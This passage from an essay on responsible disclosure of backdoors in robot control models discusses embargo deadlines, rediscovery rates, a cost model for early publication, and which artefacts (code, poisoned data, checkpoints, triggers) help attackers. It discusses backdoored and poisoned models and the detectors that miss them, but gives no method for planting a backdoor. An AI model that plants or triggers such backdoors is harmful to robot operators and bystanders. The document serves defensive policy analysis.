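Most of these remedies assume a particular backdoored model, so they don't apply to the disclosure of a new attack method. The people who can respond to a new method are its potential future victims, and their options are closer to prevention than repair.

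A group that releases checkpoints can audit them before release, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, and publish fingerprints so that users can recognise a tampered copy. A platform such as LeRobot can check recordings before it accepts them. An integrator can keep physical limits in place permanently. These steps are worth taking even if nobody publishes another attack, so a new method mostly makes them more urgent.

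Developers of detectors are in a different position, because a new attack can show that their product doesn't work. The tests of TrustVLA against GoBA and DropVLA are an example. For a finding about a method, the nearest equivalent of a vendor may therefore be whoever maintains a defence, since they have something specific to fix and can test the fix.

Researchers need the details of an attack to develop a fix. Fu and colleagues reproduced two attacks, *BadVLA* and one by Zhou and colleagues, from the published protocols. *TrustVLA* appeared 14 months after *BadVLA* and five months after the attack by Zhou and colleagues.

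## How long to wait before publishing

An embargo is worthwhile only if the flaw is likely to stay secret until a fix arrives. In November 2026 Google's Project Zero and the AI company Anthropic, which both report many software flaws, shortened their deadlines because they think AI has made flaws harder to keep secret. This is a problem for robot models, some of which take longer to repair than an ordinary program.

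### The deadlines of November 2026

On 13 November Silvanovich announced that Project Zero would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. This policy, called "Full 90", becomes "Full 60" on 2 February 2027 and "Full 30" on 3 January 2028. Vendors no longer get the 14-day grace period or the extra month for users to install a patch. Project Zero will still record whether a vendor has fixed a flaw. The team made the change partly because it now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can't keep negotiating over each one.

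Project Zero is cutting the period in steps because the vendors it consulted raised objections. An immediate cut could expose users to attacks on unfixed flaws while vendors were still learning to work faster. Vendors might also fix a minor flaw that had a deadline before a worse one that didn't. A vendor with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. The last objection seems the most relevant to robot models, since a university group that released a checkpoint two years ago may not have the staff to rebuild it in 30 days.

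Anthropic followed three days later with *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it will wait 30 days before publishing if the severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise, instead of 90 days. If a maintainer doesn't reply, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days rather than 30. Some serious flaws were still unpublished after the old 90-day limit, and Anthropic gave their maintainers another 30 days.

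Project Zero ignores a flaw's severity when setting disclosure dates, because severity affects how much harm an attack does but not how likely attackers are to find the flaw. Anthropic allows less time for more serious flaws. Project Zero's approach would be easier to apply to a poisoned checkpoint, because the severity depends on which machines run the checkpoint, and the finder usually can't know that.

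### How soon somebody else finds the flaw

Both organisations are worried about rediscovery, when somebody else independently finds the same flaw during the embargo. Anthropic explains that older disclosure policies assumed this was unlikely and that people would write fixes at human speed. Now, if one AI model can find a flaw, somebody running another model is increasingly likely to find it too, and Anthropic reports seeing this more often. Silvanovich adds that attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. In InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy similarly argues that AI agents can turn public clues about flaws in open-source projects into working exploits before an embargo ends.

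Maintainers had been discussing the problem since April on the oss-security mailing list, in a thread called *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. Stanley (2026), who coordinates reports for large projects with a maximum embargo of 90 days, described processes "bursting at the seams". Stanley was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw found by a language model, which would make an embargo pointless. Tarreau (2026) was already increasingly assuming this. Lang (2026), from Red Hat's cryptography team, reported that several independent groups using language models had found the same flaw within the embargo period. According to a later message in the thread, a malicious second finder would attack people during the embargo rather than send in a duplicate report, as a well-meaning one would.

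In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, argues that embargoes matter much less now that attackers can ask their own model to find vulnerabilities. But Valsorda thinks attackers probably have the same trouble as defenders in working out which of a model's many findings are real. If so, secrecy still has some value, because a published report from a trusted finder shows attackers which findings are real.

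Neither Anthropic nor Project Zero gives a rate of rediscovery, but a recent embargo on two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, provides some dates. The flaws could let an attacker run code on a website's server. According to *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026), the security firm Calif reported the first flaw on 11 August 2026, and another firm, Wiz, followed on 24 August. On 18 September, OpenAI, whose model Calif had used, reported further ways to exploit the same underlying error. The same night that one of the researchers mentioned a PHP bug was coming, staff at Chainguard, which distributes secured versions of software, found the same flaws with an AI model.

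The flaws' CVE identifiers leaked on 20 October, and the PHP project brought its release forward by a day to 21 October, 71 days after the first report. Chainguard had received the patch under embargo and published it more than six hours before the agreed time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said attackers were already using the flaws. The PHP Foundation, which pays some of the language's developers, said its team had found no working public exploit.

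The problem therefore stayed secret for almost as long as the repair took, even though a second team had reported it within two weeks. Under a strict 30-day limit, it would have been published on 10 September, nearly six weeks before the fix, though the limit might have made everyone work faster. But this is only one case, and the finders weren't entirely independent. Calif was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme, and Chainguard's staff had been given a hint.

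Keeping flaws private without a deadline had worked worse. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that the PHP Foundation found one of the flaws in 2024 but could not agree on a fix and stalled for months.

It isn't clear how well this evidence applies to robot backdoors. An AI model can look for a software flaw by reading the code, but it can't look for a backdoor in a robot model's weights that way, so outsiders may be slow to rediscover one. A weakness in how a platform accepts training data, like the one Bühler and Schutera described, is closer to an ordinary software flaw, so outsiders could rediscover it more easily.

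### OpenAI's stages and Red Hat's objections

OpenAI responded to the PHP case with a proposed procedure, published as part of *Patch the Planet* on 21 October, and left open how long an embargo should last. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare, such as distributors and hosting companies, get early notice.
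3. Governments become involved.
4. Once the fix and the plans for publication are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the participants publish guidance and help operators install it.

The participants would reconsider the timetable if attackers used the flaw, if details leaked, if a public patch revealed the flaw, or if slow repairs were putting users at greater risk. The maintainers would decide which organisations to tell early, based on how well each can protect others, how long it needs and whether it can keep the information secret.

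The early notice in the second stage would be useful for robot models. As Barnes (2026) explains in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, the PHP project publishes source code, and other organisations turn it into the versions that people install. The developer of a base model depends on integrators in much the same way. Some companies that heard about the PHP flaws early also prepared firewall rules, which protected websites that hadn't yet installed the patch. An integrator could use the notice period to prepare lower speed limits for its robots.

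Every organisation that receives early notice can leak it. Moussouris compares the PHP case with a 2008 flaw in the internet's domain name system. Dan Kaminsky, who found the flaw, begged other researchers not to speculate in public, but a security firm accidentally published the details 13 days after the patches came out. Moussouris thinks the research community is now too large for such a request to work.

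Red Hat, which distributes a version of Linux, objects to letting AI set the pace of disclosure. Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that speed "cannot trump the need for a human- (and trust-) driven process". A Spanish article with the same title, MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del "Vulnpocalypse"* (2026), says specialists are still needed to confirm that flaws are real, judge their effects, develop reliable fixes and advise operators. Fox wrote in October, before Project Zero and Anthropic announced their new deadlines, so the argument is about AI-driven haste in general, not 30 days in particular.

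Red Hat has also complained that the finders of a Linux flaw known as Copy Fail told the developers of the kernel, the core of the operating system, but not the companies that distribute Linux. A leak forced the researcher Hyunwoo Kim to publish another flaw, Dirty Frag, before anyone could develop patches. Red Hat's rule for leaks is similar to Project Zero's. If details get out early, Red Hat treats the embargo as broken and informs the public immediately so that customers know the risk.

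Haste may also do harm. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. They also cite a week of outages at large organisations as a sign that hurried patches were causing failures, although outages in the same week need not have the same cause. The danger is easier to see with a robot, because a hastily retrained and poorly tested model could hurt someone even without an attacker.

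### When the ordinary deadline doesn't apply

Finders have long made exceptions for unusually slow repairs. By July 2025, Project Zero had extended its deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest wait was 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown. Four flaws in the Exynos modems used in phones took between 136 and 174 days. Silvanovich says the team will still grant rare exceptions, but also advises vendors to plan for the sudden disclosure of a serious flaw and to include measures other than patches in those plans.

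As an exception, Anthropic will agree on a timetable with the vendor for software that is hard to deploy, such as software in critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. Many robots would arguably qualify, because every integrator has to rebuild its own version of the model and test it on its own machines. Vendors could also use the exception to justify unnecessary delay. Retraining a robot model often takes about a week of computing, so a vendor that asks for a year should have to explain why it needs the rest of the time and give the finder a definite end date.

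Finders allow much less time when attackers are already using a flaw. Anthropic allows seven days. Project Zero handles these flaws under a separate Google policy, which in 2025 also set a limit of seven days. Four of Project Zero's ten extensions were for flaws under the seven-day limit, and publication of those four took between 23 and 101 days. A finder who adopts the seven-day rule for robots will probably miss it sometimes.

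### An illustrative calculation

A simple model can show when it is better to publish before a fix exists. All of its inputs are assumptions, not measurements:

- A hostile party finds the flaw independently at a constant rate r per day.
- The fix is in place on every robot on day T, here day 300. This is a pessimistic case in which the developer has trouble finding the poisoned data and integrators are slow to rebuild.
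- Publication on day D, here day 90, informs attackers at once.
- Each day on which a hostile party knows about the flaw before the fix does the same expected harm.

Without publication, the chance that a hostile party knows about the flaw by day t is 1 − e^(−rt). Adding this up over all the days before the fix gives the expected days of hostile knowledge:

silence until the fix = T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r

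publication on day D = T − (1 − e^(−rD))/r

The table gives the results for a low and a high rate of rediscovery. Its last row takes into account that publication also warns operators, who can then slow their robots down, fence them off or stop using them.

| | r = 0.002 | r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to rediscovery | 500 days | 100 days |
| Chance of rediscovery within 90 days | 16% | 59% |
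| Days of hostile knowledge with silence until day 300 | 74 | 205 |
| Days of hostile knowledge with publication on day 90 | 218 | 241 |
| Cut in daily harm that makes publication the better choice | more than 68% | more than 17% |

If warned operators cut the daily harm by a fraction c, publication on day D is better than silence when

c > (e^(−rD) − e^(−rT)) / (r(T − D))

The right-hand side is the chance that no hostile party would have found the flaw yet on its own, averaged over the time between publication and the fix. At the high rate, attackers would probably have found it anyway, so publishing helps them little, and even a modest response from operators justifies it. At the low rate, publishing is justified only if operators would prevent about two thirds of the harm.

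Whether they can do this depends on the robot. A factory can remove nearly all the danger from an arm by switching it off, but a household that never hears the warning remains fully exposed. If 60% of operators stopped their robots and the rest did nothing, publishing on day 90 would be right only at the high rate. In CX Today's *Anthropic Exposes the Enterprise Patch Gap*, Danen, of Red Hat, recommends similar stopgaps for ordinary computers, using layers of protection such as firewalls until a fix is ready.

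A deadline may also lead the vendor to finish the fix sooner. Even if warnings had no effect on what operators did, publishing on day 90 would still be better if the deadline led the vendor to finish before day 157 at the low rate, or before day 264 at the high rate. Project Zero's records are consistent with such an effect but don't show how large it is.

The same assumptions also give a best day to publish, which is when the chance that attackers still don't know falls to c:

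best D = ln(1/c)/r

If warnings halve the daily harm, the best day to publish is day 69 at the high rate. At the low rate the formula gives day 347, which is after the fix, so the finder should wait for the fix. If rediscovery became three times as fast, the best wait would be a third as long, the same proportional cut that Project Zero plans, from 90 days to 30. The formula doesn't include the date of the fix, so a slow repair is not by itself a reason to keep a flaw secret for longer, provided the best day comes before the fix.

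The calculation's largest omission is the number of attackers. It gives the same result for one attacker as for a thousand, even though publication could raise the number from one to a thousand. If publication doubled the daily harm that attackers would otherwise do, warnings would have to halve the new total to break even. Severity cancels out because it multiplies the harm on both sides of the comparison. This supports Project Zero's view of severity, at least for someone who cares only about average harm. Someone who thinks a small chance of a death deserves extra weight would have to add that separately.

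### Applying this to the three cases

In the method case there may be no fix to wait for. The case for waiting also seems weaker when a fix is further off. In the calculation, at the low rate, moving the fix from day 300 to day 600 lowers the required cut in harm from 68% to 52%. Waiting for a defence could also delay it, since researchers need the details of an attack to build one. A short notice period still makes sense if someone specific can use it, such as a platform that could screen the recordings it accepts or the maintainer of a detector that the new attack defeats. Thirty or 45 days seems enough. Researchers usually wait longer than that for a conference decision, so they could give notice without delaying publication if they held back the preprint.

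For a poisoned file, the deadline depends on whether somebody planted the backdoor. If so, that person already knows about it, and the seven-day rule fits better than the ordinary deadline, although finders normally apply that rule only when they have evidence of attacks. A week gives the model hub time to check the report, remove the file and contact the users it can identify. A public notice is then needed to reach the other users. If the finder suspects the uploader, the finder should report to the hub first.

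If the finder can't tell whether anybody planted the response, they can multiply the required cut in harm by the chance that nobody did. With even odds, the 68% at the low rate becomes 34%. A finder who seriously suspects sabotage should therefore lean towards an early warning without waiting for proof. But a finder who doesn't know the trigger may need more than a week to be reasonably sure that there is a problem. Anthropic's new timetable doesn't cover flaws that AI has found and no person has reviewed, and a similar check would be sensible here.

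If the affected model is already running on deployed robots, the integrator and the operators need to hear about the problem on the first day, and the public notice can follow within about a week. If the integrator knows all its customers and can reach them directly, a longer delay before the public notice does little harm, because the people in danger have already been warned. The same delay is much harder to justify for a model that anyone could have downloaded, because the public notice is the only warning some operators will get.

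## How much to publish

After choosing a publication date, a finder still has to decide what to include. Holding back a detail protects people only if attackers need it and can't easily get it another way. A finder has more to hold back from a study of a robot backdoor than from a typical software report, because the study may come with poisoned training data and a working model as well as code.

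### Why people want exploit code

Vendors ask for a proof of concept so that they can reproduce a flaw and check their repair. They need one even more for a trained model. Cattell and colleagues point out that everybody expects such models to make mistakes, so a report that a spam filter misjudged an email is of little use to its vendor. A report is valuable when it describes a repeatable way to get past the filter. Similarly, a video of a robot arm dropping a box is poor evidence of a backdoor, since robot arms without backdoors also drop boxes.

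A finder can give the vendor this material privately, so the dispute is about whether to publish it. According to SC Magazine's *Publishing exploits early doesn’t encourage patching or help defense, data shows*, supporters of publication believe working exploits help security teams test their own networks and give companies a reason to install patches.

Defenders also use published proof-of-concept code to write detection rules, which monitoring software uses to recognize attacks. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) describes a tool that generates these rules automatically from such code. Of the 45 flaws in its evaluation, 37 already had a published rule in one of three common formats. For 33 of those, proof-of-concept code in Python had been public for a median of 22 days when the first published rule appeared. Generating rules automatically could remove much of this head start for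 attackers, but defenders would still need the code.

### Attacks after the code comes out

Most flaws with public exploit code are never seen in a known attack. *Prioritization to Prediction*, the first in a series of reports by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, found that 23% of published flaws had exploit code and 2% had appeared in real attacks. Flaws with exploit code were seven times as likely to be exploited. If that comparison is with flaws that had no code, the figures imply that attackers exploited about 6% of flaws with code and just under 1% of those without.

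*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) also describes published exploit code and attacks as only loosely linked, partly because many attackers use code that nobody publishes. It found that 2% to 5% of flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 had public exploit code by late October 2026, depending on the group of firms. The gap between these figures and 23% suggests that the two studies count exploit code differently or cover very different products.

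When exploit code is published, it usually appears quickly. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) summarises a study in which Householder and colleagues found public exploit code for 3,164 of 75,807 CVE identifiers. Half of these exploits came out within two days, though very late cases raised the mean to 91 days. The finders may have published some of the code, so this doesn't show that outsiders can reproduce an exploit in two days.

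The same paper cites research by Bilge and Dumitras on 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Disclosure evidently brings in many attackers who didn't know about a flaw, but these figures don't separate the effect of publishing exploit code from the effect of announcing the flaw.

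Later reports by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute examined what happens when exploit code comes out before a patch. According to Duo, the sixth in the series found that this gave attackers a 47-day head start, though defenders had the advantage for six of the 15 months it covered. The seventh, *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021), combined records of more than six billion vulnerabilities on 13 million machines and other assets at nearly 500 organisations with attack data from the security company Fortinet and others. Cyentia Institute reports that exploitation shifted an average of 98 days earlier when exploit code predated the patch. According to Computer Weekly, well-meaning hackers had published their code before the patch in about a third of cases.

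Kenna Security's research leaves some doubt about whether early code helps attackers, although Ed Bellis, a founder of the company, said it should remove any. In *Responsible Exposure?*, which accompanied the sixth report, the company acknowledged that published code might make attacks easier to detect without making them more common, since antivirus firms can write signatures from it. Researchers and attackers may also be interested in the same flaws, in which case some of the early attacks would have happened anyway. Project Zero reported that its own early releases did not substantially help attackers, but it gave no numbers to compare with Kenna's.

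The seventh report also found large differences between vendors. Organisations took about 22 days to fix half of their Google and Microsoft flaws, but roughly 900 days for Linux and SAP. Repairs outpaced attacks in all 24 months of the study for Google and Microsoft, but in only three months for WordPress and the industrial equipment maker Siemens. Robots are probably closer to Siemens equipment than to a web browser in this respect. If so, releasing attack code early is riskier for a deployed robot model than the average figures suggest.

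### Detail after the patch

A finder can also announce a flaw when the patch comes out and withhold the technical details for a while. Anthropic will now wait 30 days after a patch is available before it shares full details, down from 45. Project Zero has dropped the extra month it used to wait, because Silvanovich thinks it is now a reasonable, though imperfect, assumption that attackers can work out the flaw from a patch immediately. On this view, the delay gives people a false sense of secrecy, and vendors should focus on getting patches to users sooner.

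The disagreement depends partly on which attackers are considered. Someone who can work out the flaw from the patch gains little from a detailed write-up, but a less skilled attacker may still need it. Anthropic's one-month delay protects users only from the less skilled group, which presumably shrinks as AI models get better at this work. Neither organisation says how large that group is. Attackers were already quick in 2023, before the latest models existed. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* cites a study by Charrier and Weiner of 138 exploited flaws disclosed that year, which found that the average time to exploitation was five days.

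A repaired robot model may reveal less about the original flaw than a software patch does. Developers often fix a program by changing a few lines, and those lines show where the error was. Retraining a model changes large numbers of weights at once, so comparing the old and new files is unlikely to show as clearly what was wrong. However, if a dataset's host deletes three poisoned recordings, anyone with an older copy can see which ones are missing. Removing everything from the same contributor would reveal less, but would also remove some good data.

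Anthropic's 30-day period begins when a patch is available. For a robot model, that could be the day a clean checkpoint goes online, before any integrator has rebuilt its own version. If the aim is to give users time to install the repair, it makes more sense to start the period when the known integrators have a tested replacement.

### Whether the software argument carries over to AI

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) criticised AI researchers for borrowing their ideas about publication from software security. Their main example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI delayed releasing the trained weights of the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

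OpenAI's critics also drew comparisons with software security. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that holding back the weights was futile. Gokaslan also objected that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing, whereas OpenAI was waiting several. But a software vendor uses that month to write a patch, and nobody was writing one for GPT-2. It's hard to say what a patch would have been, so there was no obvious point at which the delay had served its purpose.

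Shevlane and Dafoe explain when publication helps attackers more than defenders. It helps attackers if they can use the knowledge and wouldn't have obtained it anyway. Whether it helps defenders depends on the same two conditions, and also on whether more people will work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how easily it can be distributed. Software flaws tend to have effective solutions that are easy to distribute, since a patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and can be installed automatically.

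Publishing an attack helps defenders less in some other fields. In 2003 a security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. There was no simple remedy short of replacing the whole system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because a blueprint for a centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

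Shevlane and Dafoe considered AI less favourable to publication because its misuse often exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. For example, criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse "in a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security. They considered only the effects on security, and accepted that other benefits of open science might still justify publication.

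Their main reason doesn't apply to robot backdoors, which don't depend on social habits. But they also say that physical systems are usually much more costly to change than digital ones, and a robot model is partly physical and partly digital. An integrator can replace the model file as easily as any other file, but then has to test the new model on real machines. Detectors are still unreliable, and the most dependable protections are speed limits, force limits and fences. As with the bunker in the nuclear example, nobody needs the details of an attack to install them. Operators therefore need a warning, while those who need the technical details are mostly people who build detectors and repair models.

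### Three replies

Science depends on other people being able to repeat an experiment, which is one argument for publishing more. Shevlane and Dafoe leave this benefit out of their calculation, but for robot backdoors, replication also affects security. The published success rates come from small experiments that define success inconsistently, and a misleading result can lead defenders to work on the wrong problem. This is a good reason to publish measurements in full, but a weaker reason to give everyone the attack code, since a few independent groups could repeat the experiment and report what they found.

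Another reply is that defenders who don't understand an attack will build weak defences. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, made this argument for releasing language models. A team at the University of Washington acted on it by building Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that others could learn to detect its output. Evidence from robotics supports the argument, since researchers could find TrustVLA's blind spots only because they knew how other attacks worked.

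Details about defences can help attackers too. Grover's developers found that if they discarded every article their detector caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason not to make a detector freely available. Someone planting a backdoor could likewise test it against a public detector before uploading the model.

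The last reply is that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe don't think a researcher should rely on this, because if every group does, everything will be published. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They also point out that far more people may be able to rebuild a model from a paper than could have had the original idea.

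Several groups published general methods of planting robot backdoors within about a year of *BadVLA*, so withholding one more variation probably protects few people. That reasoning does not apply to the trigger of a particular model, because the finder may be the only outsider who knows it.

Advances in AI also make withholding only the code less useful. If an AI model can turn a software patch into an exploit, it can probably turn a detailed description of a training method into a working program. A group that publishes its full method but withholds its code may therefore delay attackers much less than it would have in 2020.

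### What a backdoor study could release

The table lists what a study could release, roughly in order of how much each item would help an attacker.

| Item | What reviewers get | What defenders get | What attackers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare finding | A claim they can't check | A reason to take precautions | Knowledge that the attack is possible |
| Measurements | Evidence of how reliable the effect is | A basis for setting priorities | Some idea of which models are worth attacking |
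| General account of the method | Enough to judge the experiment's design | Advice on what access to restrict | A starting point, if they have the skill to do the rest |
| Code | The means to repeat the experiment | A realistic test for a defence | Less programming to do |
| Poisoned data | A check on what the model learned from | Samples for testing screening tools | Material to contribute to someone's training set |
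| Working poisoned checkpoint | Confirmation without retraining | A ready-made test for detectors | A finished model to pass off as clean |
| Trigger of a model in use | Proof that the model is affected | What they need to reproduce and repair the fault | The means to set it off |

Whether the idea, the code or the trained weights help most depends on the attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication matters most to people who can use a piece of knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. A new idea therefore helps skilled attackers most, code helps those who couldn't write it from the paper, and trained weights help those who can't afford the training. Cost matters less for small robot models, since Bühler and Schutera produced a working backdoor with consumer-grade hardware.

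Researchers should nearly always publish their measurements. Reviewers most need the number of trials, the result of each one, and the performance of an untampered model given the same trigger. Attackers can learn almost nothing from these about how to plant a backdoor. A group can also release the code that scores the trials and withhold the poisoning code.

A warning about a poisoned file has to include its name and digital fingerprint, along with any modified copies the finder knows of. It doesn't have to mention the trigger. An attacker could look for a copy of the named file, so it helps if the hub removes the file before the warning is published.

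Poisoned data and checkpoints can also do harm without an attacker. Someone may add the data to a larger training set, or fine-tune the checkpoint and share it under another name, without noticing the original warning. People who then get the files elsewhere won't see a label on the original download page. Researchers who release such files can also put the warning in the file names and metadata, though each will be missing from some copies.

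Some items are much more dangerous when published together, such as a backdoor's trigger and the checkpoint of the model that responds to it. Readers can do little with the trigger if the model never leaves the laboratory, because no robot elsewhere responds to it. Once the researchers release the checkpoint, anyone who runs it on a robot is exposed to attack by readers who know the trigger.

The trigger for a backdoor in a model already in use is the hardest detail to handle. The finder should share it privately with the group repairing the model. Knowing it could also help operators protect their robots, for instance by keeping a trigger object out of view. A confidential warning may work with five operators, but warning thousands amounts to publishing the trigger. It would then be safer to tell operators to slow or stop their robots, which they can do without knowing the trigger.

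Researchers can also shift the balance toward defenders by releasing a defence along with the attack, as Shevlane and Dafoe suggest. None of the five attack papers compared earlier did so. Readers could use a detector immediately, provided it had been tested against other attacks as well as the researchers' own.

### What the conferences require

Academic conferences can influence these decisions because researchers want their papers accepted. The table compares the current rules of two leading security conferences (USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy) and two machine learning conferences (NeurIPS and ICML) with those of three robotics conferences. The robotics rules come from Robotics: Science and Systems' *Call for Papers*, CoRL's *instruction for authors* and ICRA's *Important Information on Technical Papers*.

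| Conference | Notice to vendors | Code and data |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Expected before submission, under 2026 guidelines that it still recommends | Public release expected, with exceptions for adversarial risk |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2027 | Required by the rebuttal deadline | Release strongly encouraged |
| NeurIPS | Authors should follow the system owner's procedure | Enough information to reproduce the results |
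| ICML 2026 | No rule of its own | Experiments must be reproducible |
| Robotics: Science and Systems 2027 | No rule stated | Authors must release what they promised |
| CoRL 2026 | No rule stated | Details for reproduction strongly encouraged |
| ICRA 2027 | No rule stated | No rule stated |

Under USENIX's 2026 guidelines, researchers should report a vulnerability as soon as they discover it unless they have "strong and convincing reasons" to wait. Authors have to say whom they told and what happened as a result, and the conference may reject a paper if they neither reported the flaw nor justified the delay. USENIX suggests reporting widespread flaws to a coordinator such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and says that not publishing is sometimes the most ethical choice. For 2027, USENIX made the ethics appendix optional, but reviewers will still consider ethics and can reject a paper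 on ethical grounds.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy applies its notice rule to vulnerabilities in deployed systems. The rule clearly covers a backdoor in working robots and probably covers a poisoned checkpoint that people are using, but it may not cover a new method that researchers have tried only on their own copy of a model. For new modes of attack, the conference asks instead for a detailed discussion of how someone could use them for harm.

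NeurIPS asks authors who expose a vulnerability to follow the "responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". This works when the owner is a large company with a published procedure. Authors have nothing to follow if the model came from a university group without one, and following the owner's procedure would be a mistake if the owner had planted the backdoor. Ethics reviewers can't reject a paper, because NeurIPS (2026) leaves that decision to the main programme committee.

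ICML's *Research Ethics* adapts the NeurIPS code. It expects authors to discuss risks directly associated with their methods, but doesn't require them to deal fully with speculative uses of general-purpose methods. Every paper needs an impact statement, though ICML lets authors copy a standard sentence stating that no consequences need highlighting if the likely ones are well established. A paper on attacking robots would presumably need a fuller statement.

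For every accepted paper, ICML now also publishes the original submission and the reviews alongside the final version. If a reviewer persuades the authors to cut a passage that would help attackers, readers can still find it in the original submission. The call for papers mentions no exception, so authors need to leave such material out from the start or arrange something with the organisers.

The robotics conferences are concerned with other kinds of harm. Robotics: Science and Systems has rules to protect human participants, animals and the environment. It also treats failure to release promised code or data as a violation that can get the paper withdrawn, so authors who may later decide their code is too dangerous to release shouldn't promise it. CoRL's *instruction for reviewers* describes tests on real hardware as the strongest evidence for methods meant for physical robots. Researchers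 can meet that standard with measurements and video, without releasing a poisoned model.

This research has appeared at venues such as NeurIPS, CVPR and IROS more often than at the security conferences, which have the strictest notice rules. A notice rule at the machine-learning and robotics conferences would therefore cover more of these papers than a stricter one at the security conferences. For the rule to be useful for new attack methods, those conferences would have to ask authors whether anyone, such as a platform that accepts training data, could act on early notice, and whether the authors had contacted that party.

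### Sharing with some people

Researchers can share code and data privately. USENIX, for example, asks authors to submit theirs for review even if they won't make them public. Only the committee members assigned to the paper may see the material, and they must keep it confidential. This lets them check the results before publication, but it doesn't help a group that wants to test a new detector a year later.

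That group could ask the researchers for access. Grover's developers initially gave the larger weights to people who emailed them, then released the weights publicly several months later. NeurIPS suggests a similar arrangement for high-risk models, with users agreeing to a code of conduct before they get access. Reading the requests and deciding whom to trust is hard for a student to take on shortly before graduating. A single recipient can also repost the files. For a working poisoned checkpoint, the researchers could avoid that risk by running other people's detectors on their own machines and returning the scores.

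Restrictions on some files needn't apply to the rest. In its 2026 call for artifacts, USENIX accepts that authors may have to withhold an exploit for an unfixed flaw, but still expects them to publish whatever else they can. It will reject papers that withhold material without a satisfactory reason. USENIX's main 2026 call also lets authors withhold attack methods until defences are in place. That could take only weeks for software, but nobody knows when a dependable defence against robot backdoors will exist, so authors who rely on this exception should set a date to reconsider.

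## Disclosure when the product can injure people

People who work in software security accept that some flaws will become public before a fix exists, partly because most of the harm can be undone. Makers of cars and heart implants can't rely on that. When researchers began finding security flaws in their products, these manufacturers combined the software disclosure rules with older product safety measures, such as recalls and notices to patients. Robot makers have so far adopted more from software disclosure than from product safety.

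### The Jeep recall of 2015

Security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek found that they could take control of a Jeep Cherokee remotely through its entertainment system. They told the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, about their findings as their work progressed.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2014 | The researchers report a weakness in the entertainment system |
| March 2015 | They report that it lets them send commands to the rest of the car |
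| May 2015 | They report that the attack works over the mobile phone network |
| Early July 2015 | The company, its supplier and the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, receive the research |
| 16 July 2015 | Fiat Chrysler releases an update, which an owner or dealer has to install from a USB stick |
| 21 July 2015 | *Wired* describes how the researchers disabled a Jeep on a motorway with a reporter driving |
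| 24 July 2015 | Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million vehicles, and the phone network is already blocking the attack |
| August 2015 | The researchers publish their technical paper |

A fix came out before the flaw became public, which is a success by software standards. But the car couldn't download the fix itself, and owners who hadn't heard about the danger had little reason to get it. Nine months of private reports had led only to this optional update, while the recall came three days after the article. Publicity probably prompted the recall, although NHTSA had also known about the research for some weeks.

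A recall can find the people at risk in a way that a security advisory cannot, because carmakers can trace owners through registration records and write to each of them. Fiat Chrysler also knew better than the researchers which vehicles had the affected equipment. Miller had estimated that about 471,000 vehicles were vulnerable, a third of the number the company recalled. Even so, roughly a quarter of recalled cars in the United States are never repaired.

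NHTSA then did some of what a coordinator does in software by checking whether the recall was adequate and asking which other carmakers had bought similar units from the same supplier. CERT/CC can ask such questions too, but a company is freer to ignore them.

The block on the phone network stopped the demonstrated attack within days, without any action by owners. It did not repair the cars, but it made the slow part of the repair much less urgent.

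The demonstration drew criticism because it put the reporter and other drivers in danger. The researchers could have made the same point in an empty car park. Fiat Chrysler objected to the publication of "how-to" information. The researchers had told *Wired* that they would hold back one part of the attack, which had taken them months to develop.

### The immobiliser paper, 2012 to 2015

An immobiliser prevents a car's engine from starting unless it recognises a chip in the key. Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Baris Ege, of Radboud University in Nijmegen and the University of Birmingham, found weaknesses in one such chip, Megamos Crypto, which Volkswagen and several other carmakers used. They told the chip's manufacturer in November 2012, nine months before they planned to present their paper at the USENIX Security conference. According to Radboud University, they also urged the manufacturer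 to inform its customers.

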